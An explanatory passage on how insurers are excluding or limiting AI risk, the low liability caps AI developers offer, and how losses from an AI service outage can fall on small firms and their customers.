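Insurers are preparing to cover less AI risk. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses from corporate policies. One proposed exclusion, from W. R. Berkley, applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a claimant's allegation alone could remove cover.

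An insurer with an approved exclusion may not use it. AIG has one available but says it has no current plans to apply it. Hindustan Times reports that Marsh, the largest insurance broker, will advise clients to look elsewhere if their insurer imposes AI exclusions. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers now cover falls under policies that neither explicitly include nor explicitly exclude it. Many deployers therefore have cover that nobody has tested in a large joint loss.

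CSIS puts the upper limits of AI-specific policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer. That would be plenty for a repair firm, but the insurer's capacity matters more when thousands of customers claim at once. None of the 26 policies, extensions and exclusions that Leung and colleagues examined covered the accumulation of losses across customers. Some products also exclude ordinary deployers. For example, AXA XL's 2024 AI extension covers companies that build or run their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT.

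Developers can't buy enough cover either. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, and Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Some developers have considered setting up their own insurers, but CSIS points out that this only sets aside the company's money and adds nothing to the cover available to deployers.

Developers commonly protect business customers against copyright claims, but for most other harms, including injury, discrimination and defamation, they usually cap their liability at a year's fees. Large deployers can absorb some of the losses above the cap, so CSIS expects the burden to fall hardest on small firms and consumers. A repair firm that pays $1,200 a year for its AI service and loses $60,000 in a three-day outage would recover at most $1,200 from the developer, and nothing from an insurer that excludes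 AI. If the remaining $58,800 loss bankrupts the firm, customers who have paid deposits may lose them.
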